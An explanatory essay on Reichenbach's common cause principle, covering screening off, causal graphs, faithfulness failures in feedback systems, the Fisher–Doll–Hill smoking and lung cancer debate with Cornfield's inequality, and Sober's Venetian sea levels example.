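# Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle and What Correlation Can Show About Causation

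## What the common cause principle says

According to Reichenbach's common cause principle, if two events happen together more often than they would by chance, then one causes the other or both have a common cause. Hans Reichenbach, a German-born philosopher of science, set out the principle in *The Direction of Time*, which he left unfinished at his death in 1953 and which his wife Maria edited for publication in 1956. His example is a room in which both lamps suddenly go out. Both bulbs could have burned out at the same moment by coincidence, but that is so unlikely that people look for a blown fuse or some other break in the lamps' shared power supply.

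Reichenbach intended the principle for a theory of time's direction that would derive the difference between earlier and later from the statistics of causes and effects. His other examples are as simple as the lamps. Hofer-Szabó, in *The Reichenbachian Common Cause*, collects them: several actors fall ill with food poisoning on the same evening, and two neighbouring geysers spout irregularly but always together. Spohn, in *On Reichenbach's Principle of the Common Cause*, traces the principle to the old doctrine that every event has a cause. Reichenbach's version is weaker because it requires a cause only where two causally unrelated events are correlated. It also allows causes that only make their effects more likely, whereas the old doctrine assumed sufficient causes.

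### Correlation and the four conditions

Two events A and B are independent if the probability that both happen equals the product of their separate probabilities. They are correlated if it does not:

p(A & B) ≠ p(A) × p(B)

The correlation is positive if the left side is larger and negative if it is smaller. Reichenbach wrote only about positive correlations, but his principle also covers negative ones, because a negative correlation between A and B is a positive correlation between A and not-B. For example, if vaccinated people fall ill less often than others, vaccination is positively correlated with staying well.

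These probabilities describe the process that produces the events. Data are only evidence about them, and can show a pattern (a sample association) without any underlying correlation. Venetian sea levels and British bread prices, for example, show such a pattern because both have risen for centuries.

Now the principle itself. If A and B are correlated, then A causes B, or B causes A, or some earlier event C is a common cause of both. In the last case C meets four conditions, where p(A | C) stands for the probability of A given that C has happened:

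1. p(A & B | C) = p(A | C) × p(B | C)
2. p(A & B | not-C) = p(A | not-C) × p(B | not-C)
3. p(A | C) > p(A | not-C)
4. p(B | C) > p(B | not-C)

The first two conditions require A and B to be independent among the cases where C happened and among the cases where it did not. Reichenbach described this by saying that C "screens off" A from B. This means that someone who already knows whether C happened learns nothing about A from learning whether B happened. The other two conditions make A and B each more likely with C than without it, which is a minimal requirement for a cause.

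The three-way wording, now in general use, goes slightly beyond what Reichenbach wrote. He had in mind simultaneous events, neither of which can cause the other, so a common cause is the only remaining explanation. Spohn traces the wider version to the philosopher Wesley Salmon, while Glymour, in *As Time Goes By*, adopts it as Elliott Sober's reading of Reichenbach.

The four conditions entail the correlation, and the proof is short. Write c for the probability of C. Write a₁ and a₀ for the probability of A with and without C, and b₁ and b₀ for the same two probabilities of B. Conditions 1 and 2 give the first line below, and the second line needs no conditions at all:

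p(A & B) = c·a₁b₁ + (1 − c)·a₀b₀

p(A) × p(B) = [c·a₁ + (1 − c)·a₀] × [c·b₁ + (1 − c)·b₀]

Multiply out, subtract the second from the first, and the terms collect into

p(A & B) − p(A) × p(B) = c(1 − c)(a₁ − a₀)(b₁ − b₀)

Conditions 3 and 4 make the last two factors positive, and c lies strictly between 0 and 1, so the product is positive. C explains the correlation in the sense that two processes will produce it if they both depend on C but otherwise run independently of each other. The formula also covers cases that Reichenbach left out. If C makes both events less likely, the last two factors are both negative, so the correlation is still positive. If C makes one event more likely and the other less likely, the correlation is negative.

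Hofer-Szabó takes a further consequence from a 1976 paper by Patrick Suppes and Mario Zanotti. The correlation between A and C, measured in the same way as the one between A and B, is c(1 − c)(a₁ − a₀). So the correlation between A and B equals the correlation between A and C multiplied by b₁ − b₀, which is below 1 in all but the extreme case. A factor that is only weakly correlated with A or with B therefore cannot account for a strong correlation between them.

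### The theatre troupe

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) supplies numbers for Reichenbach's example of a small touring theater company. Occasionally the leading man is too ill to perform and an understudy replaces him, and the same thing happens to the leading lady. Both events are rare, but they tend to fall on the same night because the actors usually eat together and the restaurant's food is sometimes tainted.

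Let the food be tainted with probability 0.1. Each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 if it is tainted and 0.1 if it is not, and given the state of the food, one actor's illness has no bearing on the other's. Then:

- Each actor is ill with probability 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.17.
- Both are ill with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 on a tainted night and 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 on any other.
- Over all nights, both are ill with probability 0.1 × 0.64 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.073.
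- If the illnesses were independent, the figure would be 0.17 × 0.17 = 0.0289.

The gap of 0.0441 is what the formula predicts: 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.7.

Suppose the stage manager hears that the leading man is ill and knows nothing about the dinner. The probability that the leading lady is ill too rises from 0.17 to 0.073/0.17, or about 0.43. If the manager already knows the food was bad, the probability that she is ill is 0.8 both before and after the news about the leading man, so the bad food screens off one illness from the other.

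When both actors are ill, the manager can infer that the food was tainted, but only with some risk of error. The probability that the food is tainted and both actors fall ill is 0.1 × 0.64 = 0.064, and the total probability that both fall ill is 0.073, so the probability that the food was tainted, given that both are ill, is 0.877. In about one double illness in eight, the two illnesses are a coincidence. The principle supports a conclusion about a kind of event. Since the two illnesses are correlated in general, something in the company's life generally links them, but this does not show that a common cause produced the illnesses on any particular night.

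Reichenbach's conditions assume a single cause that is either present or absent, which is too narrow. The earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle*, by Frank Arntzenius, gives the example of Harry and Johnny, two unrelated commuters who normally take the 8 a.m. train from New York to Washington. Both dislike full trains and like dining cars, so their choices of train are correlated. Some correlation remains among days when the train is full, because the dining car still influences both men, and among days when it has a dining car, because crowding still influences them. The correlation disappears only when both factors are held fixed. The general version of the principle therefore allows a set of common causes, each with any number of values, and requires the correlated events to be independent once all the causes are fixed. These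 conditions no longer guarantee a correlation, because the effects of two common causes can cancel.

### Two claims in one

The principle makes two claims that can be disputed separately. The first is that two correlated events have a common cause whenever neither causes the other. The second is that this common cause screens the events off from each other. San Pedro and Suárez (2008), in *The principle of common cause and indeterminism*, class the first claim as metaphysical and the second as methodological, and note that philosophers have contested both. The physics paper *Quantum common causes and quantum causal models* (2016) divides the principle in the same way, into a "qualitative" part, the existence of a causal link, and a "quantitative" part, the screening off. The quantitative part applies only when the correlation is due purely to common causes, and only to the complete set of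 them.

The word "complete" matters because a partial common cause need not screen anything off, as the commuters show. Spohn gives an argument that a complete one will, which he finds at its fullest in the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. Suppose C is a common cause of A and B, but A and B are still correlated among the cases where C happened. The leftover correlation needs an explanation just as the original one did, so it must have a common cause of its own. Fixing that cause too will reduce the correlation further or leave a new remainder to explain. The search ends only when no correlation remains, and at that point the causes found screen off A from B.

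This is persuasive as long as every leftover correlation has a cause, which is what the first claim asserts. Someone who thinks a cause can act by pure chance and still produce its two effects together will see no reason to keep searching. Nancy Cartwright's chemical factory example uses this idea against the principle. The common cause in the factory is known, but it does not screen off the correlation between its effects. Sober's example of sea levels and bread prices challenges the first claim instead, since the two seem to have no common cause.

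### Causal graphs and the causal Markov condition

Since the 1980s, statisticians, computer scientists and philosophers have generalized Reichenbach's idea using causal graphs, which are diagrams of variables joined by arrows from cause to effect, with no loops. A variable's direct causes are its parents, and all the variables you can reach from it by following arrows are its descendants. The graph for the theatre troupe has two arrows, one from the food to each actor.

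In a chain, X → Y → Z, Y passes on the influence of X to Z. In a fork, X ← Y → Z, Y is a common cause of X and Z. In both, X and Z are normally correlated, and holding Y fixed removes the correlation. Y can therefore meet Reichenbach's four conditions in either case, so the conditions are at best necessary for being a common cause and do not define one.

In the third arrangement, X → Y ← Z, Y is a collider, an effect of both X and Z. Holding it fixed can create a correlation instead of removing one. In *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, Papineau (2025) supposes that anxiety and body weight are uncorrelated and that each raises blood pressure. Among people with the same high blood pressure, the two become negatively correlated, because a patient who is not anxious is more likely to be heavy. Selecting cases by the value of a collider can therefore create a correlation between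 causally unrelated things, which can mislead people who study hospital patients or bombers returning from a raid. Statements of the principle need to make an exception for such correlations or specify that the correlation is present before any selection.

Reichenbach was wrong about common effects. According to Glymour, he held that a common effect usually satisfies the same four conditions as a common cause, and he used only the exceptional cases, where no later event matches the earlier one, to fix the direction of time. The formula above shows the mistake. If E is a common effect of independent causes A and B, replacing C with E makes the left side zero. One of the factors on the right must then also be zero, which would leave E uncorrelated with one of its causes. A yes-or-no effect that is correlated with two independent causes therefore cannot screen them off from each other, though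 Glymour notes that exceptions exist when the effect has three or more values. In fact, colliders reveal the direction of causation. If X and Z are independent, but dependent once Y is fixed, only the collider fits among the three arrangements, and modern search algorithms look for this pattern.

The general rule that ties graphs to probabilities is the causal Markov condition: given its direct causes, a variable is independent of everything that is not its effect. An equivalent formulation is that the probability of any complete state of affairs is a product, with one factor for each variable given its parents. For the troupe this means

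p(T & L & M) = p(T) × p(L | T) × p(M | T)

where T is the tainted food and L and M are the two illnesses. The same rule holds with any of the three negated, so five numbers (one for the food and two for each actor) settle the probabilities of all eight possible nights.

The Markov condition implies the common cause principle. Suppose X and Y are correlated and neither causes the other. Under the condition, two variables are independent unless a path of arrows connects them, and a path with a collider does not connect them while the collider is left free to vary. So there must be a path between X and Y without a collider. The arrows on this path cannot all point towards Y, since X does not cause Y, and they cannot all point towards X, since Y does not cause X. Going from X to Y, a change from arrows pointing towards Y to arrows pointing towards X would create a collider, so the arrows must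 first point towards X and then towards Y. The variable where they change direction is therefore a common cause of X and Y. The full set of common causes also screens off X from Y, though the proof takes more care because a common cause on one path can be a collider on another.

This derivation does not prove Reichenbach's principle from something deeper, because the usual justification of the Markov condition already relies on the principle, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains. That justification is a theorem that Judea Pearl and Thomas Verma published in 1991. In the theorem, each variable is a fixed function of its parents and an error term, which stands for every influence that the graph omits. If the error terms are independent of one another, the Markov condition holds. The standard reason for assuming independence is that the graph already includes every common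 cause of its variables, so the error terms have no causal connection with one another. But inferring independence from the lack of a causal connection requires the common cause principle. The theorem therefore extends the principle from the error terms to the variables, without justifying it for the error terms.

One response is to build the independence of error terms into the definition of causation. Papineau proposes that X causes Y if and only if X is an ancestor of Y in a system of deterministic laws whose error terms are independent. Reichenbach's principle then follows, but only for quantities that such a system covers, and Papineau accepts that rising time series, selected samples and entangled particles fall outside it. Spohn proves a variant of the principle from his own theory of probabilistic causation, and he too leaves quantum physics aside. These derivations show what a believer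 in the principle is committed to, but they are unlikely to persuade a sceptic, who can reject the accounts of causation they start from. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) argues that some systems have no complete and realistic model that satisfies the Markov condition, and therefore that adding variables will not always rescue it. The paper recommends a search for criteria for when a model satisfies the condition.

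### Causes that leave no correlation

The principle allows an inference from correlation to causation, but not from causation to correlation. Suppose there are two fair coins and a third variable that records whether they differ. Both coins cause the record, yet the record is correlated with neither. The probability that the record reads "different" is one half whether the first coin lands heads or tails. Papineau describes Pearl's version of the case, in which a bell rings when the coins match. The influence shows up in the statistics only when all three variables are considered together, because once the first coin is fixed, the second determines the record.

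Concluding that two variables have no causal link takes a further assumption, faithfulness, which is that variables are independent only where the causal graph requires it. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, gives the slogan "no correlation without causation" for the Markov condition and "no causation without correlation" for faithfulness.

The usual defence of faithfulness is that it fails only when probabilities or effects balance exactly. This is true of the coins. If the second coin has a 0.6 chance of heads, the record is "different" with probability 0.4 after heads on the first coin and 0.6 after tails, so a correlation appears. An example that Papineau takes from the philosopher Germund Hesslow also depends on an exact balance. Contraceptive pills promote thrombosis directly, but they also prevent pregnancies, which promote thrombosis too. If the two effects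 cancelled exactly, women on the pill would have thromboses at the same rate as other women. Pills and thromboses would each be correlated with pregnancy but not with each other, so an investigator who trusted faithfulness would have to conclude that thrombosis causes pregnancy. Papineau regards an exact cancellation as a fluke. He takes near-cancellation more seriously, because researchers work from finite samples and can easily mistake a small correlation for none.

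In Kennaway's cases, the correlation disappears because of how the system works, not by luck. A thermostat is designed to keep a room at a set temperature whatever the weather, so it removes the correlation between furnace output and room temperature that would reveal the furnace's effect. The furnace burns hard on a cold day and barely runs on a mild one, but the room is at 20 degrees on both. From a log of furnace output and room temperature, the furnace appears to have no effect on the temperature.

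Kennaway simulated the simplest controller of this type. Its output rises while the controlled quantity is below target and falls while it is above. The controlled quantity is the sum of that output and an outside disturbance, which corresponds to the weather. He varied the disturbance at random for 1,000 seconds and computed coefficients of linear correlation, which run from −1 to 1. The coefficient was 0.002 between the output and the controlled quantity, and 0.043 between the disturbance and the controlled quantity. In this set-up, anything below about 0.05 is indistinguishable from zero. The coefficient between the disturbance and the output was −0.999, although the disturbance influences the output only through the controlled quantity. A longer run or different controller settings would not restore the missing correlations, and the better the controller, the harder its effect is to detect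 from correlations.

None of this contradicts Reichenbach. The one strong correlation, between weather and furnace, does have a causal link behind it, since cold weather cools the room and the drop in temperature switches the furnace on. But the furnace and the temperature affect each other, and causal graphs as defined here don't allow such loops. Kennaway finds that the attempts he reviews to extend the graphs to loops all rest on assumptions that exclude control systems. A linear correlation coefficient can also miss a link that is visible in a second-by-second record. In another of Kennaway's examples, the voltage and current of a capacitor, the link is no longer visible even in the record once the readings are far enough apart in time.

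An experiment on such a system can also be misread. A candle next to a thermostat makes the rest of the room colder, because the thermostat registers the warmth and turns down the furnace. An observer who knew about the furnace but not the thermostat might look for a device that detects candles. Kennaway advises treating a missing response as a clue. If a disturbance ought to change some quantity but doesn't, something is probably holding that quantity steady, and the next step is to find out what else changed.

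## Smoking and lung cancer: three explanations for one correlation

Deaths from lung cancer in England and Wales rose from 612 in 1922 to 9,287 in 1947. Some doctors attributed the rise to better diagnosis, while others suspected an environmental cause, mainly polluted air or tobacco. By the late 1950s several large studies had found that lung cancer was far more common among smokers, and the dispute was now about why. The common cause principle allows three explanations: smoking causes lung cancer, lung cancer causes smoking, or something else causes both. The principle holds in this case, but it does not determine which explanation is correct.

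### The hospital study and the follow-up studies

In *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung*, Doll and Hill (1950) compared the smoking habits of 709 lung cancer patients with those of 709 patients without cancer. Each lung cancer patient was matched with a patient of the same sex and five-year age group, usually in the same hospital. Twenty London hospitals notified Doll and Hill of patients with cancer of the lung, stomach or bowel, and interviewers asked these patients a set list of questions. The interviewers also questioned the matched patients. Doll and Hill counted as a smoker anyone who had smoked at least one cigarette a day for at least a year.

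| | Lung cancer patients | Patients without cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Men who had never smoked | 2 of 649 | 27 of 649 |
| Women who had never smoked | 19 of 60 | 32 of 60 |
| Male smokers on 25 or more cigarettes a day | 26.0% | 13.5% |

A study that starts from sick people cannot measure the risk of falling ill, because the investigators decide how many sick and how many other people to include. But it can compare the odds of being a smoker, which were 647 to 2 among the men with lung cancer and 622 to 27 among the other men. The ratio of these odds is about 14. For a rare disease, the odds ratio is close to the relative risk, the risk among smokers divided by the risk among non-smokers. The figure of 14 is very uncertain because only two of the men with lung cancer were non-smokers.

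Doll and Hill also had to show that the pattern did not come from how they gathered the data. Their interviewers nearly always knew which patients had lung cancer, and could have pressed them harder about smoking. This could be tested because the interviewers had also questioned 209 people whom they wrongly believed to have lung cancer. These people's smoking habits matched those of the other patients, not those of the real lung cancer patients. It remained odd that 61.6% of the smokers with lung cancer said they inhaled, against 67.2% of the smokers without cancer.

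Doll and Hill named all three explanations. They rejected the idea that cancer led to smoking, because the smoking had always begun before the symptoms. They rejected a common cause because they could not think of one that would produce both smoking and, 20 to 50 years later, lung cancer. The second reason is much weaker than the first, since there may be a common cause that no one has thought of.

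Later investigators recorded people's smoking habits first and then tracked deaths, so the results did not depend on sick people remembering their habits correctly. According to *The case against the cigarette*, the American Cancer Society followed 187,783 white men aged 50 to 69 for 44 months. Lung cancer killed 127.2 per 100,000 a year among men who had smoked cigarettes and 12.8 among men who never had, a relative risk of about 10. The rate rose with the number of cigarettes smoked and was lower in men who had quit. *Two Surgeon General's reports on smoking and cancer* gives a combined relative risk of 10.8 for the seven follow-up studies in the US Surgeon General's 1964 report, with single studies ranging from 4.9 to 20.2.

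### Fisher's two alternatives

Ronald Fisher, the statistician and geneticist who had made random assignment standard in agricultural experiments, thought the medical authorities had concluded too soon that smoking causes lung cancer. In two letters to the British Medical Journal, *Alleged Dangers of Cigarette-Smoking* (1957), he named two other explanations that nobody had yet excluded. In *Cigarettes, Cancer, and Statistics* (1958) he gave the general reasoning: if A and B are associated, A may cause B, B may cause A, or some other factor may cause both. This is close to the common cause principle, though Fisher does not mention Reichenbach, whose book had come out two years earlier. Assigning smoking at random would have ruled out the last two possibilities, but researchers could not force a thousand teenagers to smoke thirty cigarettes a day.

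The first alternative was that early disease leads people to smoke. Lung cancer develops for years before it shows, and Fisher supposed that this stage involves a slight chronic inflammation. People light a cigarette to console themselves for minor irritations, so someone with an inflammation too slight to feel might smoke more than others. Fisher said only that he could not exclude this. Doll and Hill's tables are evidence against this explanation. Of the 688 smokers with lung cancer, 302 had smoked for at least forty years, so the inflammation would usually have had to start in youth. Patients with other diseases of the lungs and airways did not smoke appreciably more than patients with diseases elsewhere, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that irritated lungs make people smoke.

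Fisher thought a common cause more likely, and proposed the genotype, a person's genetic make-up. Inbred strains of mice nearly always differ in their cancer rates, so he expected the rates of smokers and non-smokers to differ too if the two groups differed genetically. To show that they did differ genetically, he turned to twins. Identical twins have the same genes, while fraternal twins are no more alike genetically than other siblings. In *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes* (1958), he reported that among adult male twins in Germany, the two brothers had distinctly different smoking habits in 12 of 51 identical pairs (24%) and 16 of 31 fraternal pairs (52%).

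An anonymous writer in the *New Scientist* objected that identical twins may copy each other more than fraternal twins do. Fisher replied in *Cancer and Smoking* (1958) with a second set of twins, mostly female, from the London psychiatrist Eliot Slater. It included 27 identical pairs separated at or soon after birth, and only 4 of these differed in their smoking, against 5 of the 26 identical pairs who grew up together. These data answer the objection well and support Fisher's claim that genes influence smoking. But a common cause must affect both smoking and lung cancer, and the twins were evidence only for the effect on smoking. For the effect on lung cancer, Fisher had the mice and a known link between blood group A and stomach cancer.

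Fisher also stressed that there were fewer inhalers among the cancer patients than among the patients they were compared with. Heavy smokers inhale more often than light smokers, and the cancer patients included more heavy smokers, so they should have included more inhalers even if inhaling did no harm. He wrote that anyone who blamed the smoke should also believe that inhaling protects against cancer. Doll and Hill had already found that the difference disappeared when they compared the cancer patients with all the other patients they had interviewed and allowed for age and sex. Inhaling still had no visible effect, which they accepted as a puzzle, perhaps to do with where smoke particles settle.

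Fisher was right that the higher rate of lung cancer among heavy smokers is not independent proof that smoking causes the disease, since a gene that comes in stronger and weaker forms could produce the same gradient. He also argued against smoking as the cause on the grounds that lung cancer was rising faster in men although smoking had spread more among women. This overlooks the delay before the disease appears. Doll and Hill had pointed out that most women then of cancer age had never smoked or had only recently begun. Fisher conceded that his gene could not explain the rise in lung cancer over time, but replied that the rise and the difference in rates between smokers and non-smokers need not have the same cause.

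### Why the correlation cannot choose

Write S for smoking and L for lung cancer. The probability that a person has both factors in two ways:

p(S & L) = p(S) × p(L | S) = p(L) × p(S | L)

The joint probability of smoking (S) and lung cancer (L) can always be written as P(S)P(L|S), which corresponds to the graph S → L, or as P(L)P(S|L), which corresponds to L → S. So even unlimited data on these two variables would not favour one arrow over the other. An unmeasured gene that causes both smoking and lung cancer can fit the same data.

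Measuring a variable M that lies between the two doesn't settle it either. Under the causal Markov condition, the three graphs without a collider give these products:

S → M → L: p(S) × p(M | S) × p(L | M)

S ← M ← L: p(L) × p(M | L) × p(S | M)

S ← M → L: p(M) × p(S | M) × p(L | M)

Since p(S) × p(M | S) and p(M) × p(S | M) both equal p(S & M), the first product equals the third. The same step with L in place of S shows that the third equals the second. All three graphs therefore fit the same probabilities, and the only independence each implies is between S and L given M.

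The theatre troupe example shows that a common cause and a causal chain can produce exactly the same probabilities. In the original story, each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 when the food is tainted. Suppose instead that the leading man falls ill first, with probability 0.17, and that his illness somehow taints the food, so that the food is tainted with probability 0.471 if he is ill and 0.024 if he is well. The food then affects the leading lady as before. The probability that he is ill, the food is tainted and she is ill is 0.17 × 0.471 × 0.8 = 0.064, as in the original story, and the other seven combinations of food and illness also have the same probabilities in both stories. We can tell which story is absurd only from what we know about food and illness.

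Only the collider, S → M ← L, produces a different pattern. It cannot explain the correlation on its own, whatever M is, because it would make smoking and lung cancer independent in the general population.

This limits what computer programs can learn about causes from data alone. A standard type, best known from the PC algorithm, tests which variables are independent given which others and looks for all the causal graphs that fit. Two graphs imply the same independences exactly when they link the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only those whose two causes have no arrow between them. The program draws an arrow where all the fitting graphs agree on the direction and a plain line where they do not. If smoking causes cancer by way of tar in the lungs, and the data cover only smoking, tar and cancer, the program returns two plain lines. More data will make the lines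 more certain but will not add an arrowhead. Some programs go further by assuming a form for the causal laws, for instance that effects are linear and the error terms do not follow a bell curve, and their arrows are only as reliable as that assumption.

If we know enough about another variable, we can use it to tell whether smoking causes lung cancer or a gene causes both. Suppose the price of cigarettes affects how much people smoke, can affect lung cancer only through smoking, and shares no common cause with cancer. If smoking causes cancer, price and cancer are correlated overall but independent among people who smoke the same amount. If a gene causes both smoking and cancer, smoking is a collider, because both price and the gene affect it. Price and cancer are then independent overall but correlated among people who smoke the same amount. Our assumptions about price have to come from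 outside the data. Researchers now use inherited genes in the same way.

### How strong the gene would have to be

Fisher wrote that one could confidently infer causation only if the smoking classes were genetically alike. This condition is stricter than necessary, because a small genetic difference cannot produce a tenfold difference in risk. In *Smoking and lung cancer* (1959), Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues worked out how large the genetic difference would have to be to do so.

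Suppose smoking has no effect and a gene does all the work. Let a proportion p₁ of smokers and p₀ of non-smokers carry the gene. Carriers get lung cancer with probability r₁ and other people with probability r₀, whether or not they smoke. That last clause is Reichenbach's screening off, and the argument depends on it. Then:

risk among smokers = r₀ + p₁(r₁ − r₀)

risk among non-smokers = r₀ + p₀(r₁ − r₀)

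The relative risk R is the first line divided by the second. Subtract it from p₁/p₀, put both over a common denominator, and most of the terms cancel:

p₁/p₀ − R = r₀(p₁ − p₀) / (p₀ × risk among non-smokers)

If the gene raises the risk of cancer and smokers have the higher risk, the gene must be more common among smokers, so the right side cannot be negative. Hence p₁/p₀ ≥ R, which means the gene must be at least R times as common among smokers as among non-smokers.

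According to *Semiparametric sensitivity analysis* (2021), Cornfield and colleagues worked with a relative risk of 9. If 10% of non-smokers carry the gene, at least 90% of smokers must carry it for the gene to fully explain that relative risk. Exactly 90% is enough only if r₀, the risk of lung cancer without the gene, is zero. If more than one non-smoker in nine carries the gene, it can't fully explain the relative risk even if every smoker carries it.

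The gene must also have a large effect on cancer. Smokers' risk cannot exceed r₁ and non-smokers' risk cannot fall below r₀, so r₁/r₀ must be at least R too. *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (2015) credits this second condition to Schlesselman. The two requirements also interact. Write s for p₁/p₀ and g for r₁/r₀. For given s and g, the relative risk is highest when every smoker carries the gene, and that gives

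R ≤ g × s / (g + s − 1)

If all smokers and 10% of non-smokers carry the gene, s is 10, and g must be 81 to produce a relative risk of 9. VanderWeele and Ding proposed the E-value in 2017. It is the smallest value that s and g can both have if a common cause is to explain the whole relative risk R, and it equals R + √(R(R − 1)). *Using large language models for sensitivity analysis in causal inference* (2026) gives the example of a relative risk of 3.6, for which the E-value is 6.66. For a relative risk of 9, it is about 17.5.

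These bounds hold for any unmeasured common cause, including a combination of many genes, or of genes and temperament. They are tighter for heavy smokers, whose relative risk is higher. Doll and Hill estimated a relative risk of about 50 for people who smoked 25 or more cigarettes a day, though they called the estimate speculative. At that figure, no more than 2% of non-smokers could carry the gene. A weaker gene could still account for part of the association. To raise a true relative risk of 3 to an observed 9, it would have to be at least three times as common among smokers as among non-smokers.

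The inequality does not rule out such a gene. Fisher's twin data had gone some way to showing that smokers differ genetically from nonsmokers, but the inequality shows that the difference must also be large enough to explain the correlation. Cornfield and colleagues wrote that nobody had found or suggested a factor of the required strength. Fisher had suggested a gene but had given no figure for its effect on lung cancer.

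### The genes that affect smoking

Geneticists have since confirmed that genes influence whether people smoke, the part of Fisher's theory that his twin data supported. *Genome-wide association study of smoking trajectory and meta-analysis of smoking status*, which combined data on 842,717 people, identified 99 places in the genome associated with taking up smoking.

The best-known candidate for a common cause is in a region of chromosome 15 that contains genes for nicotine receptors, the proteins through which nicotine acts on nerve cells. *Familial Lung Cancer* reports that variants there raise the risk of lung cancer by a factor of 1.29 in people with one copy and 1.80 in people with two. *Bridging the clinical gaps* reports that a variant of one of these genes, CHRNA5, is also associated with heavier smoking, with an odds ratio of 1.33 among 38,617 smokers. Cornfield's inequality requires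 a factor of at least 9 for both smoking and lung cancer. If we allow such a variant 1.8 for both s and g, which is generous for smoking, the formula above gives a relative risk of at most 3.24/2.6, or about 1.25.

Moreover, the variant, smoking and cancer seem to form a chain rather than a fork. *Smoking exposure alters splicing of the nicotinic acetylcholine receptor subunit CHRNA5* describes how the variant makes the receptor less sensitive to nicotine, so carriers smoke more to get the same effect and take in more carcinogens. If so, the variant should not raise the risk of cancer in people who do not smoke. Hjelmborg, Korhonen and colleagues, in *Lung cancer, genetic predisposition and smoking*, cite a combined analysis of 14,900 lung cancer patients and 29,485 other people in which the variant was not a risk factor among non-smokers. If the variant raises the risk of cancer by making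 people smoke more, it is evidence that smoking causes cancer.

The first three studies to identify this region disagreed about whether it acts through smoking or directly. *Association study of nicotinic acetylcholine receptor genes* found that a neighbouring variant was associated with lung cancer among African Americans who had never smoked, with an odds ratio of 1.58 and a 95% confidence interval from 1.12 to 2.26. Some variant there may therefore also have a direct effect, but any such effect would be far too small to explain the correlation between smoking and lung cancer, as Fisher's hypothesis requires.

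Adding up many variants does not change this. *Association of smoking and polygenic risk with the incidence of lung cancer* scored about 346,000 people on their inherited risk of lung cancer. The highest-scoring fifth developed the disease at 1.73 times the rate of the lowest-scoring fifth, or 1.69 times after adjustment for how much they had smoked. Close relatives also share variants that have not yet been discovered. *Lung cancer In non-smokers* gives an odds ratio of 1.51 for people with a parent, sibling or child with lung cancer.

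### Twins who differ in smoking

Fisher compared twins to find out whether genes influence smoking. Identical twins of whom only one smokes provide a more direct test of his theory, because they share all their genes, including those that nobody has identified. If a gene caused both the smoking and the cancer, both twins would have the same risk. Kaprio and Koskenvuo note in *Cigarette Smoking As a Cause of Lung Cancer and Coronary Heart Disease* that researchers had long regarded such pairs as the critical test, but that the first studies found only small differences in mortality.

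Such pairs are uncommon and lung cancer is rare, so the test needed many twins. Hjelmborg and colleagues used the national twin registries of Denmark, Finland, Norway and Sweden, with 115,407 twins whose smoking was on record before any diagnosis. Over a median of 28.5 years, 1,508 of them developed lung cancer. In 3,274 identical pairs, one twin had smoked and the other never had. Exactly one twin got lung cancer in 40 of these pairs, the smoker in 35 and the non-smoker in 5. If Fisher's genetic explanation were right, the split should have been about even. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which the two groups develop the disease over time, was 5.4. This estimate is imprecise because there were so few cases, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.1 to 14.0.

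If shared genes produced part of the association, the gap between smoker and non-smoker should be narrower in identical twins, who share all their genes, than in fraternal twins, who share about half. The hazard ratio for fraternal pairs was 5.0, so there is no sign of this, although the interval for identical twins is wide enough that a moderate narrowing is possible. The registries recorded smoking long before most of the cancers, which also makes Fisher's other suggestion, that early disease leads people to smoke, unlikely.

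Twins can still differ in things other than genes, such as their jobs or the air they breathe, and one of these might be correlated with smoking. By Cornfield's inequality, such a factor could explain a ratio of 5.4 only if it were at least about five times as common among the smoking twins as among their siblings and raised the risk of lung cancer at least fivefold.

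## Venetian sea levels and British bread prices: two quantities that rise together

In 1987 the philosopher Elliott Sober proposed the sea level in Venice and the price of bread in Britain as two quantities that are correlated but not causally linked. Both have risen for centuries, so years with a high sea tend to be years with expensive bread, yet it is hard to believe that either affects the other or that anything causes both. In *Venetian sea levels, British bread prices* (2001), Sober defended the example against several attempts to explain it away. He claims more generally that if two causally independent processes each have a quantity that keeps rising, whether for certain or only on average, the two quantities will be correlated. If he is right, the principle's first claim, that such correlations have a common cause, is false.

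### The eight-year table

Sober illustrates the point with figures for eight years, which San Pedro, in *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices*, reproduces in a 2010 reassessment of the example:

| Year | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sea level | 22 | 23 | 24 | 25 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 31 | 26.5 |
| Bread price | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 14 | 15 | 19 | 20 | 11.625 |

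Let A be the event that the sea level is above its average in a given year, and B the event that the bread price is above its average. Both happen in years 5 to 8 and neither happens in years 1 to 4. If every year counts equally, p(A) and p(B) are each 1/2, and p(A & B) is also 1/2. If A and B were independent, p(A & B) would be 1/4.

The figures themselves are correlated almost as strongly as the yes-or-no events, with a linear correlation coefficient of 0.990. The year-to-year changes are much less correlated. The sea rises by 1, 1, 1, 3, 1, 1 and 1, and the price of bread by 1, 1, 4, 4, 1, 4 and 1, which gives a coefficient of 0.471.

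Seven changes are too few for Sober's figure of 0.471 to mean much, and the figure depends entirely on one of them. The sea rose by the same amount in all but one interval, and the larger rise came in one of the three intervals when bread rose by 4. If the two series were unrelated, that larger rise would have been equally likely to fall in any of the seven intervals, so the coefficient would have been 0.47 with probability 3/7 and −0.35 with probability 4/7.

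### Sober's argument

The association has three possible explanations, which San Pedro traces to Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour and, before them, to the statistician Udny Yule. There may be an unobserved common cause, the sample may be unrepresentative, or the data may mix populations that have different causal structures and so different probabilities.

Sober rules out a common cause by stipulating that the sea level and bread prices are "both increasing for endogenous reasons", each for its own. He rules out an unrepresentative sample because a longer record would show the same pattern. He accepts the remaining explanation, the mixture, and concludes that the principle fails because the mixture contains no common cause.

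San Pedro objects that Sober cannot just assume there is no common cause. One might propose industrialisation, which has warmed the oceans and changed wages and prices. But the objection matters little, because Sober needs only two causally independent quantities that both rise, and the world must contain many such pairs even if sea levels and bread prices are not one of them.

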